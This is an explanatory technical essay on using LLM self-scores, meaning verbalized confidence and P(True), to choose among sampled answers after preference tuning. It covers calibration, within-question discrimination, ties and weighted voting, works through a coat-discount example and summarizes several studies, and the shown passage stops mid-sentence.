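# Verbalized confidence and P(True) for choosing among sampled answers after preference tuning

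## How a model scores its own answers, and what selection needs from the scores

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. It can therefore give different answers to the same question. Developers make use of this by sampling several answers in the hope that at least one is right, but it is hard to choose which one to return to the user.

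A shop cuts the price of an $80 coat by 25% and then takes another 10% off the reduced price, so the coat now costs $54. Suppose a model is asked for the final price five times and answers 54, 52, 52, 54 and 52. The 52s come from adding the two discounts and taking off 35%. The user wants one number, and a majority vote returns 52, which is wrong, although the model gave the right answer twice.

Each of the five answers is a *candidate*, meaning one of several answers sampled from the same model for the same question. *Best-of-n selection* means sampling n candidates, scoring each one, and returning the one with the highest score. Its accuracy can't exceed *pass@n*, the chance that at least one of the n candidates is correct, because no scoring method can return a correct answer that the model never produced. Pass@n is often well above the accuracy of a single attempt. *On the Limits of Test-Time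 Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 13.0 percentage points between one attempt and five for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agentic tasks.

The score can come from a separate model or from the model that wrote the answers. A *self-score* is any score that a model gives its own answer, whether as a written confidence, a rating, or a probability that the answer is correct. Self-scores are attractive because they need no second model or extra training.

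Most chat models have gone through *preference tuning*, which complicates the use of their scores. Developers first fine-tune a model on example responses, which gives an *SFT model* (for supervised fine-tuning). Then people or another model pick the better response from each of many pairs, and developers train the model to favor the winners. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives a response a numerical score. They then adjust the chat model, often with an algorithm called PPO, so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Neither method, in its standard form, checks the model's confidence against the facts. Tuned models tend to give nearly every answer a confidence score in a narrow band near the top of the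 scale, which is called *compression*. If a model writes 95 beside almost every answer, it matters for selection whether the model has lost the ability to tell which answers are better or has only moved the whole scale up.

Reward models can also be used after training to choose among sampled answers. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe best-of-n as sampling candidates from a reference model and returning the one with the highest predicted reward. This works very well with perfect rewards but, according to *Majority of the Bests*, much worse with the imperfect rewards that real reward models supply. A wide enough search will find candidates whose scores are high by mistake. If the search for high scores goes too far, true quality falls, which is called *overoptimization*. Self-scores are also imperfect, so they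 could in principle fail the same way.

### Asking for a number, or reading a probability

*Verbalized confidence* is a confidence score that the model writes out. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, get it in two steps. The model first reasons through the question and gives an answer. The program then appends a short text, phrased as if the model were still writing, that begins "Now I will rate my confidence in the proposed answer", gives a scale of 0 to 100, and ends just after an opening bracket. The model continues the text, and the number it writes is the score.

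Other papers word the request differently. *VecCISC* (2026) prompts the scoring model to act as a reviewer of multiple-choice answers and give a value between 0 and 1. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) show the model its earlier answer in a separate pass and have it pick one of ten ordered classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range. With only ten possible scores, any set of more than ten candidates must contain ties.

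*P(True)* scores an answer using the probabilities the model computes for every token in its vocabulary before one is picked. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer, asked them whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "True" as the score. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead ask the model to rate its confidence as 0 or 1 and use the probability of "1", because the answers to some of their test questions are themselves "True" or "False" and the old wording seemed to confuse the models.

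The same prompt also gives a cruder score, the 0 or 1 that the model writes. Suppose the probability of "1" is 0.97 for one coat answer and 0.88 for another. P(True) ranks the first answer higher, but a model that always writes its most likely token will write "1" for both, so their written scores are tied.

Scoring an answer can take very little extra computation. In the set-up of Taubenfeld and colleagues, the model reads about 20 extra tokens and generates one, compared with the hundreds of tokens in a typical answer. This requires prefix caching, which not every system supports. The software stores its computations on the question and answer, then reuses them when the confidence prompt arrives. Requesting the answer and the confidence in one response would be simpler, but the request might change the answer, and the group wanted to compare selection methods on identical answers.

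Self-scoring can also be expensive. Buvanesh and colleagues allow the scoring model up to 32,000 tokens of output per call, enough to rework a problem at length before writing a rating. A written rating also varies from one run to the next, so they average several. If $s_m^{(i)}$ is the rating of candidate $i$ in round $m$, its final score after $M$ rounds is

$$\hat{s}^{(i)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m^{(i)}$$

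and the program returns the candidate with the largest $\hat{s}^{(i)}$. Scoring each candidate on its own in this way takes $M \cdot n$ calls, or fifteen calls for three rounds on the five coat answers. A single-token reading and a long re-examination both count as self-scores, but it would be rash to assume that a finding about one carries over to the other.

The other practical difference is access. Verbalized confidence needs only the model's text, so it works with any chat service. P(True) needs token probabilities, which are available to anyone who runs an open-weight model and through some commercial interfaces, including OpenAI's, but not others. Even when the probabilities are available, extracting them can take extra steps. Kumaran and colleagues could read GPT-4o's through its interface, but for DeepSeek's model they had to switch from always taking the most likely token to random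 sampling before they could extract any.

Token-level certainty, which often appears alongside these two scores, summarizes how concentrated the model's probabilities were while it wrote the answer. It doesn't involve asking the model about the finished answer, so it is not a self-score as the term is used here, though researchers evaluate it with the same tools.

### Calibration and discrimination

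*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model gives 0.8, 80% are right. The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort all $N$ answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

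$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(S_b) - \mathrm{conf}(S_b)\bigr|$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of answers in bin $b$, and zero is a perfect result.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an awkward property of ECE with a toy case. If a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and is right with frequency $a$, its ECE is $|a - q|$. So a model that always writes 0.9 and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30. If its accuracy rises to 90% and its confidence stays the same, its ECE falls to zero, even though the score still contains no information about which answers are right. Comparisons of a model's ECE before and after tuning should take this into account, because tuning can change accuracy as well as confidence.

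Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the common measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score, or squeezing them all into the range from 0.90 to 0.99 without reordering them, doesn't change it.

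In practice, one score can be better calibrated than another without being better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares verbalized confidence with the log-probabilities of the answer tokens as predictors of whether an answer is correct. Verbalized confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13 against 0.20, but its AUROC was no better (0.74 against 0.76). Similarly, when Kadavath and colleagues added more worked examples to the P(True) prompt, calibration improved much more than AUROC.

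AUROC can mislead when used to judge confidence scores for selection, because researchers usually compute it over all the answers to all the questions in a test, while selection only compares answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones right 5% of the time. Its confidence is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. Calibration is perfect, with an ECE of zero, because confidence matches accuracy in both groups. If the test has as many easy questions as hard ones, the pooled AUROC is 0.95. A correct answer comes from an easy question 95% of the time and a wrong answer comes from a hard one 95% of the time, so the correct answer has the higher confidence in $0.95 \times 0.95 = 90.25\%$ of pairs. Another 9.5% of pairs tie and count half, which brings the total to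 0.95.

If this model samples five answers to a hard question and gives each a score of 0.05, picking the highest score amounts to picking at random. The user gets a correct answer 5% of the time, the same as if the model had answered once. If the samples are independent, at least one of the five is correct with probability $1 - 0.95^5$, about 23%, but the scores don't help find it. They are useful for telling which questions the model can handle, but not for choosing among its answers to the same question.

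Scores can be better at separating prompts than at separating answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a language model as a judge of other models' responses, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena (a site where people compare chatbots) and four responses per prompt. The judge's scores had a 0.47 correlation with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 within a prompt, and choosing by them captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice. These figures don't directly measure how well a model scores its own answers. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to self-scoring because it tested token-level certainty in five models. For every model and metric, the scores were better at identifying which questions the model tends to get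 right than at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

The quantity that matters for selection is *within-question discrimination*: how often a correct candidate outscores a wrong candidate for the same question. Write $R_q^+$ for the correct candidates for question $q$, $R_q^-$ for the wrong ones, and $c(y)$ for the score of candidate $y$. The measure of Taubenfeld and colleagues is then

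$$\mathrm{WQD}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\;\sum_{y \in R_q^+}\;\sum_{y' \in R_q^-} \bigl[\,c(y) > c(y')\,\bigr], \qquad N = \sum_q |R_q^+|\cdot|R_q^-|$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not, and $N$ is now the total number of pairs. Questions on which all the candidates are right, or all are wrong, supply no pairs and drop out.

This formula weights every pair equally, so it favours questions of middling difficulty. With 30 candidates per question, as in their experiments, a question with 15 right and 15 wrong answers supplies 225 pairs, while a question with one right answer supplies 29. Zhou and colleagues instead compute an AUROC for each question and average over questions. Both choices are defensible, but the pair-weighted formula gives much less weight to hard questions with a single correct candidate, where good selection would help most.

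### The maximum and the weighted vote

Back to the coat. Let the model write these confidences for its five answers:

| Candidate | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 (correct) | 95 |
| 2 | 52 | 90 |
| 3 | 52 | 90 |
| 4 | 54 (correct) | 85 |
| 5 | 52 | 80 |

The first and fourth candidates are correct and the other three are wrong, which makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The first candidate scores higher than all three wrong ones, and the fourth scores higher than only the fifth, so within-question discrimination is 4 out of 6, or 67%. Best-of-n selection returns the first candidate, so the user gets the right price.

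Suppose tuning makes the model more confident and the scores become 99, 98, 98, 97 and 96. Three wrong answers now have confidences of 96 or more, so calibration is terrible, but the first candidate is still chosen because it still has the highest score. Any change that keeps a question's scores in the same order leaves the choice the same, even if the change is different for every question. The choice depends only on which candidate scores highest, so the order of the others can change too.

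A weighted vote is more demanding. The plain majority vote, which the literature calls self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues let each candidate vote with a weight that depends on its self-score $c_i$:

$$\tilde{c}_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(c_j/T)}$$

The method selects the answer with the largest total weight. The temperature $T$ sets how much the scores affect the weights. As $T$ grows, the weights even out and the method approaches a plain majority vote. As $T$ shrinks towards zero, all the weight shifts to the highest-scoring candidate and the method approaches best-of-n.

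At intermediate values of $T$, the result depends on the spacing of the scores. The first set of coat scores was 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. At $T = 0.05$, the two 54s get 59% of the weight, so the right answer wins. At $T = 0.1$, they get 49% and it loses. The compressed scores, which run from 0.99 down to 0.96, keep the same order, but at $T = 0.05$ they give the 54s only 43% of the weight, and the vote returns 52. Dividing $T$ by five, to 0.01, restores the original weights exactly, because the compressed scores are one fifth as far apart. Taubenfeld and colleagues tune $T$ separately for each model and each kind of score largely for this reason.

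The accuracy of a score-weighted vote is a poor measure of how well the scores rank answers. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which four candidates share the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the only correct candidate scores 2. The ranking is perfect, so best-of-n would choose the correct answer, but a vote that adds up the raw scores chooses the wrong one, 4 to 2. A vote can also be right when its weights are nearly meaningless, because a solid majority of the candidates are correct.

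### Ties

The compressed scores so far have all been distinct, but written scores often tie. Suppose the tuned model uses only two numbers and gives the five coat answers 95, 95, 95, 95 and 90. No pair has switched order, but four answers share the top score, two right and two wrong. Picking one of the four at random gives the correct price half the time, whereas selecting by the finer scores gave it every time.

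Whether a metric registers this loss depends on how it treats ties. AUROC gives a tie half credit, which Zhou and colleagues include explicitly in their definition. Buvanesh and colleagues report a ranking error, the share of pairs of a correct and a wrong candidate that the scores put in the wrong order. Their text describes an error as a higher score for the wrong candidate, but their formula also counts every tie as an error. Studies of best-of-n also need a rule for ties at the top score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), where a judge gives scores from 0 to 100, the earliest of the tied responses wins. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) counts a success only when the correct response alone has the top score.

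Applied to the coat, the rules give this:

| Measure | Scores 95, 90, 90, 85, 80 | Scores 95, 95, 95, 95, 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, half credit for ties | 67% | 67% |
| Discrimination, no credit for ties | 67% | 33% |
| Ranking error, ties count as errors | 33% | 67% |
| Best-of-n, earliest of the tied candidates wins | correct | correct |
| Best-of-n, sole winner required | correct | wrong |

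When ties get half credit, the coarser scores look exactly as good as the finer ones, although they halve the chance of returning the right price if ties are broken at random. The fourth row says "correct" only because a 54 happened to come first. If all the scores are equal, they are useless for choosing an answer, and they have an AUROC of 0.5, a discrimination of zero under the strict rule, and a ranking error of 100%.

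Taubenfeld and colleagues' formula uses a strict inequality, which would give no credit for ties, but their results make it doubtful that they computed the measure that way. The written 0-or-1 score reaches 52.2%. Under a strict rule, such a score wins a pair only if the correct candidate gets 1 and the wrong one gets 0. A score unrelated to correctness would do that in at most a quarter of pairs, so 52.2% would be strikingly good, yet this score helped their weighted vote least. Giving ties half credit or leaving tied pairs out would explain the number. Their appendices don't include a rule for ties, though one caption there calls 50% the chance level. That caption is for P(True) results, and P(True) is a probability with many decimal places that seldom ties exactly, so chance would be 50% under any of these rules.

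Ties are common enough for this to matter. In Landesberg's benchmark the judge's coarse scores tied in 67% of the pairwise comparisons.

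## The case that overconfidence leaves the ranking usable

A bathroom scale that reads five kilos too high still picks out the heaviest person in the house. The case for trusting self-scores after preference tuning starts from the same observation. Let $c_i$ be the score of candidate $i$ before tuning, and suppose tuning turns it into $f(c_i)$, where $f$ is strictly increasing, so that a higher input always gives a higher output. Then

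$$\arg\max_i f(c_i) = \arg\max_i c_i$$

and best-of-n selection returns the same candidate as before. Supporters of this argument accept that tuned models are overconfident. In their view, overconfidence of this kind ruins the number as a probability and does no harm to the choice among answers.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general version for reward models, and the mathematics is the same for any score. Give each answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's possible answers to that question that score lower. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at rank $u$. If the scores have no ties, the expected quality of the answer that best-of-n returns is

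$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

where $n u^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the winner's rank. The scores themselves don't appear in the formula, so no strictly increasing change to them can affect the result. The formula also shows which part of the ranking matters. With five candidates, the winner comes from the top fifth of the ranking 67% of the time. With 64, it comes from the top hundredth almost half the time.

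Some distortions, such as ties, fall outside the argument. If a model writes 95 for every answer it would once have rated above 85, the order of those answers can't be recovered from the scores. Stated scores are especially prone to ties because they can't go past the top of the scale.

Noise is a problem if tuning brings the scores closer together without reducing the noise. Suppose a correct answer's rating averages 80, a wrong one's averages 70, and each rating varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. The correct answer gets the higher rating about 92% of the time. If tuning moves the averages to 90 and 88 but leaves the standard deviation at 5, the correct answer wins only 61% of the time, and a program would have to average 25 ratings of each answer to get back to 92%. If tuning instead shrinks the noise by the same factor as the gap between the scores, the correct answer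 still wins about 92% of the time.

Overconfidence distorts the ranking most when it raises wrong answers more than correct ones. If tuning adds two points to a correct answer rated 95 and eight points to a smooth-sounding wrong answer rated 90, the wrong one ranks higher, 98 to 97. Random errors can have a similar effect if they are largest on poor answers, because the top score among many samples then tends to belong to a poor answer overrated by chance. Gui and colleagues show that this can make best-of-n worse than random selection. In one of their simulations, adding candidates eventually lowered quality even though the score had a rank accuracy of 0.828.

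The argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that tuning acts like a strictly increasing function on the confidence scores of each question's answers. It also requires the ranking to have been good before tuning.

### Early evidence from RLHF models

Kadavath and colleagues found evidence that P(True) ranks answers well in models without preference tuning. They sampled answers to trivia, arithmetic, story-completion, math and coding problems from models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the largest models, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) typically lay close to 0.5, so scores can bunch together even without preference tuning. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped more on short-answer tasks than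 on code and long math solutions. Best-of-n sampling already produces the extra answers, so this would be easy to try.

Their evidence on tuned models is a single test that they call a "quick experiment". They took a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and its calibration looked very poor. They then applied a temperature of 2.5, which means dividing the model's raw token scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities. When there are only two options, such as "True" and "False", a temperature $T$ changes a probability $p$ into

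$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of $T = 2.5$, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.86, 0.97 becomes 0.80, and 0.90 becomes 0.71. This single setting largely fixed the model's calibration on three evaluations.

The adjustment's success suggests that the original scores were already in the right order, because the formula is strictly increasing and can't reorder them. Suppose it lowers 0.99 to 0.86 and 0.90 to 0.71, and answers with those adjusted scores are right 86% and 71% of the time. Then the original scores, though overconfident, gave the more accurate group of answers the higher score.

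Good calibration after a temperature adjustment doesn't prove that tuning preserved the ranking, because calibration can be good when discrimination is poor. For example, a model might separate answers into groups that were 95% and 45% right before tuning, but only into groups that were 75% and 65% right afterwards. Adjusting the temperature could still make the second set of scores look well calibrated. The calibration curves also pool many questions, so they can't show how well the model ranked answers to the same question. Kadavath and colleagues didn't measure ranking in the tuned model or test its P(True) on its own sampled answers. They also warn that more intensive RL training might distort calibration in ways a temperature can't fix.

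A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether RLHF models could put a useful confidence into words. They used factual questions from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and they found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities. They report P(True) for only one model, gpt-3.5-turbo. Its calibration errors depend a good deal on how the prompt asks for the number:

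| Confidence from gpt-3.5-turbo | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Number written together with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Numbers written together with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Number requested after one guess | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |

The last row is the closest to best-of-n selection, where the program asks for a score on an existing answer. In that row, verbalized confidence does slightly better than P(True) on two datasets and worse on SciQ. The large improvements come from asking for the confidence score together with the answer, especially when the model also gives several alternative answers.

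This test also put P(True) at a disadvantage because the commercial service didn't supply token probabilities. Tian and colleagues instead asked the true-or-false question repeatedly and counted how often the model output "True". With ten samples, an answer whose real P(True) is 0.97 gets ten out of ten about 74% of the time, and one at 0.99 does so about 90% of the time. Counting would therefore erase most of the small differences that remain in a compressed score.

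To assess ranking, the paper reports the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, which measures how accurate a system is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about. The confidence the model stated alongside a single guess scored higher than P(True) on all three datasets (0.879 against 0.826 on TriviaQA, for example). This measure depends on the model's accuracy as well as the order of its scores. Because it uses one answer per question, it also can't show whether the model would correctly rank several candidate answers to the same question. The paper's comparison of Llama-2-70B with its RLHF-tuned chat version gives less support to the argument that tuning preserves order, since the tuned model's token probabilities were generally worse on both calibration and this measure.

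### Thirty answers to each question

The best evidence for a usable ranking comes from Taubenfeld and colleagues, who tested the within-question ranking directly. They used nine instruction-tuned open-weight models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, three each from Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each model answered about 17,000 questions 30 times each. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school math), MATH (harder math), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and Big-Bench-Hard (assorted reasoning tasks).

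The model then scored each of its own answers, and the group combined them in a vote using the softmax weights described earlier. To estimate accuracy with only five or ten answers, the group averaged the results of 500 random sets of each size drawn from the 30. They then calculated how many answers a plain majority vote needed to match the weighted vote's accuracy. Ten answers weighted by P(True) did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones on average, which is 46% fewer answers.

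| Self-score | Calibration error after temperature scaling | Within-question discrimination | Answers saved at a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Written 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The written 0 or 1 has by far the best calibration but is the worst at selecting answers, probably because it takes only two values. If a model writes 1 beside almost every answer, a fitted temperature only has to lower that 1 to the model's average accuracy, and the calibration error nearly vanishes. Almost all the candidates for a question still have the same score, whereas P(True), read from the same prompt, separates them.

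In this table, calibration doesn't predict how well a score selects answers, but within-question discrimination puts all four scores in exactly the right order. P(True) is better calibrated than the written 0–100 score and also selects better, so the results don't show that bad calibration helps. The fourth score, the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer as it wrote them, had the worst calibration error (0.090). It still ranked answers better than the 0–100 score, with discrimination of 59.0%, and saved slightly more (31%).

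The weighted vote can use P(True) even when the scores are very close together. Suppose the five sampled answers are A, A, A, B and B, with P(True) values of 0.93, 0.94, 0.93, 0.99 and 0.985. Adding the raw scores for each answer gives A 2.80 and B 1.975, so A wins. The scores are so similar that this is hardly different from counting three votes against two.

Now use softmax weights with a temperature of 0.02:

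$$\begin{aligned}
\text{weight of A} &\propto e^{0.93/0.02} + e^{0.94/0.02} + e^{0.93/0.02}\\
\text{weight of B} &\propto e^{0.99/0.02} + e^{0.985/0.02}
\end{aligned}$$

A gap of 0.06 between two scores becomes a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, between their weights. B gets 91% of the total and wins. At a temperature of 1, A wins again with 59%, and the changeover comes at about 0.13. (This temperature acts on the finished scores of competing candidates, whereas the one in Kadavath and colleagues' test acted on the model's token scores.)

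If B is right, the low temperature helped by letting the vote use the model's correct ranking, but if A is right, it threw out a correct majority over a difference of a few hundredths. The method is therefore worth using only if such small differences tend to favor the correct answer, and there is some evidence that they do. When the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored a correct and a wrong answer to the same MATH question, the correct one had the higher P(True) more often as the gap between the scores widened, and the rise was almost steady. Taubenfeld and colleagues think earlier attempts at confidence-weighted voting failed because the scores, though informative, were too similar to affect the vote without rescaling.

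To check whether low scores went with visibly bad reasoning, two PhD students read 90 responses without seeing the scores or the correct answers. They found signs of poor quality in 67% of the responses the model had scored low relative to its other answers, and in 33% of those it had scored high. Unfinished calculations appeared in 22% of the low-scored responses and 2% of the high-scored ones, while wavering between several options was about as common in both. The sample isn't representative, because it included only MMLU-Pro questions on which the weighted and plain votes disagreed. Still, the difference suggests that P(True) responds to something in the reasoning.

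### How much the ranking contributes

An average discrimination of 62.3% is modest when chance is 50%. Suppose one of five candidates is correct, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The correct candidate would then get the top score about 32% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. That is a worthwhile gain from a short prompt, but the user would still get a wrong answer about two times in three. Results also varied widely, from 53.5% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on Big-Bench-Hard to 81.4% for the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K. All 36 combinations of model and dataset were above 50%, which is stronger evidence for a usable ranking than the average is.

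The reduction in sampled answers also looks more impressive than the gain in accuracy. With ten sampled answers, weighting by P(True) raised accuracy over a plain vote by 1.1% in relative terms, which would take a model from 70% to about 70.8%. Adding answers to a plain vote soon improves accuracy very little, so matching even a small gain takes many extra answers.

A more serious objection is that voting may be doing most of the work. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this by dropping the vote and returning the single answer with the highest P(True), which is best-of-n selection:

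| Use of P(True) | Accuracy against a plain vote, 5 answers | Accuracy against a plain vote, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Return the highest-scoring answer | −1.9% | −4.5% |
| Use the scores only to break tied votes | +1.3% | +0.7% |
| Weight every vote | +1.6% | +1.1% |

Choosing the highest-scored answer (best-of-n) was less accurate than ignoring the scores and counting votes. Picking the best of ten answers was about as accurate as a plain vote over 5.4 answers, and picking the best of five matched a vote over 4.5, so doubling the number of candidates added the equivalent of about one vote. The scores were still somewhat informative, since a vote over five answers normally beats a single answer, but agreement among the answers was more informative. Counting votes as usual and using P(True) only to break ties gave most of the improvement that came from weighting the votes.

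*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* reports a similar gap for a measure of token-level certainty. On the same sets of 256 responses, accuracy was 79.63% with a rank-weighted vote and 73.85% with best-of-n, which picks the top-ranked response. Both results fit a score that is right somewhat more often than wrong, because a vote averages out the score's mistakes while best-of-n depends entirely on one response. Best-of-n is still the only option for tasks such as writing an essay or a long program, where no two answers match, and the gains from weighted voting may not carry over to those tasks.

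The tuned temperature is another weak point, because tuning it required questions with known answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues fitted each temperature on a 10% held-out sample drawn from all four datasets. But a single number can't contain much information about the test, and P(True) also did reasonably well without tuning. Raw P(True) weights saved 32% at a budget of ten, and softmax weights at an untuned temperature of 1 saved 30%.

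Tuning mattered much more for the written 0–100 score, which saved 30% with a tuned temperature but saved nothing and lowered accuracy by 1.4% at a temperature of 1. This result suggests that the program left the scores on their 0–100 scale, where a five-point difference would multiply an answer's weight by about 148. If so, the vote would behave almost like best-of-n and do worse than a plain vote for the same reason. Best-of-n needs no temperature, so this objection applies only to the weighted vote.

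All nine models in the experiment had also already been instruction-tuned, so the results show that a usable order exists after tuning, but not that tuning preserved it. Showing that would require comparing the same model before and after tuning. If the untuned versions had scored 62%, the argument that tuning preserves the order would look strong, but if they had scored 75%, tuning would have removed about half of the scores' advantage over chance.

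### Later models and harder questions

The nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and later work has found that the usefulness of P(True) depends heavily on the model and the task. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested five open-weight models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model chose the option it gave the highest average token probability, then judged in a separate prompt whether that choice was true or false.

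On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 0.555 for the model's probability for the chosen option. P(True) had the worse calibration error (0.239 against 0.166), so it ranked answers well despite being badly calibrated. On TruthfulQA, the same model's P(True) fell to 0.667, while adding up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens gave 0.742 without a second prompt.

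Other models did worse. TinyLlama, the smallest, had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so its wrong answers usually got higher scores than its right ones. Inflating the scores of a good ranking without changing their order could not produce that result. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had an AUROC of 0.463 on ARC-Challenge, also below chance. The wording of the prompt also mattered in some cases. Changing only the opening sentence of the verification prompt lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.620 to 0.548.

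Phalod concludes that self-verification is informative only under some conditions, and that users should validate it on their own task first. That seems right, but the failures should count somewhat less because TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model answered only about 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options, and the test didn't let the DeepSeek model, a reasoning model, write out its reasoning. The study also compares one answer per question across many questions, so it doesn't measure how well P(True) ranks several answers to the same question.

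Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, did measure that, for five reasoning models on one science benchmark and three math competitions. Their per-problem AUROCs, averaged within each benchmark and then over the four benchmarks, come to:

| Model | P(True) | Written 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
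| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.46 | 0.50 |

P(True) beat the written score in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, so the advantage that Taubenfeld and colleagues found mostly holds. But both scores are weaker than before. P(True) averages 0.57, with individual results from 0.441 to 0.724, and the written score averages 0.53. The math competitions are small (AIME 2025 has 30 problems), so a single result just under 0.5 means little, but Ministral3-14B was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks. The larger GPT-OSS model also ranked its answers worse than the smaller one did.

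Iwase and colleagues got a better signal from the same models by cutting each solution off three quarters of the way through, having the model finish it again, and checking whether it reached the same answer. This test had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations, with results from 0.537 to 0.801. The models' behavior therefore contained information about correctness that P(True) often missed.

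*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) suggests a reason why newer models gain less from scoring themselves. It compares how 21 post-trained models check their own solutions, solutions from the same model family, and solutions from other families. For reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek, checking helped most across families and hardly at all when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. The proposed hypothesis is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so checking it again adds little. Most of the remaining wrong answers would then be ones the model's own checking can't catch.

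## The case that preference tuning leaves too little to rank

The case against trusting self-scores after preference tuning is that tuned models give too many of their answers the same top score. This is worse than scoring every answer too high by the same amount, which would leave their order intact. When answers share a score, no correction to the scores can show which one is best.

If tuning adds 12 points to every score on a scale that ends at 100, scores of 70 and 80 become 82 and 92 and stay in order, but 89 and 96 both become 100. Lowering the temperature of a weighted vote can't separate the last two, because it magnifies differences between scores and these scores are now equal.

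Answers to the same question are the most likely to end up with the same score. They come from the same model, face the same difficulties and often share much of their reasoning, so their scores start out close together. Suppose two candidates would get scores $d$ points apart on a fine scale, but the model rounds to multiples of $w$. If the pair is equally likely to fall anywhere between the multiples, the chance of a tie is

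$$P(\text{tie}) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{w}\right)$$

Rounding to multiples of 5 makes scores 2 points apart tie 60% of the time, but it never makes scores 30 points apart tie. A model can therefore keep a decent pooled AUROC even when it can no longer rank two answers to the same question.

### Seven models near the top of the scale

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of crowding. The study, which publicly registered its hypotheses and analysis plans, tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters: two Llama models, two Qwen models, one each from Mistral and Gemma, and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Each model answered 524 TriviaQA questions once, always taking the most likely token, and was prompted to follow each answer with a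 confidence from 0 to 100.

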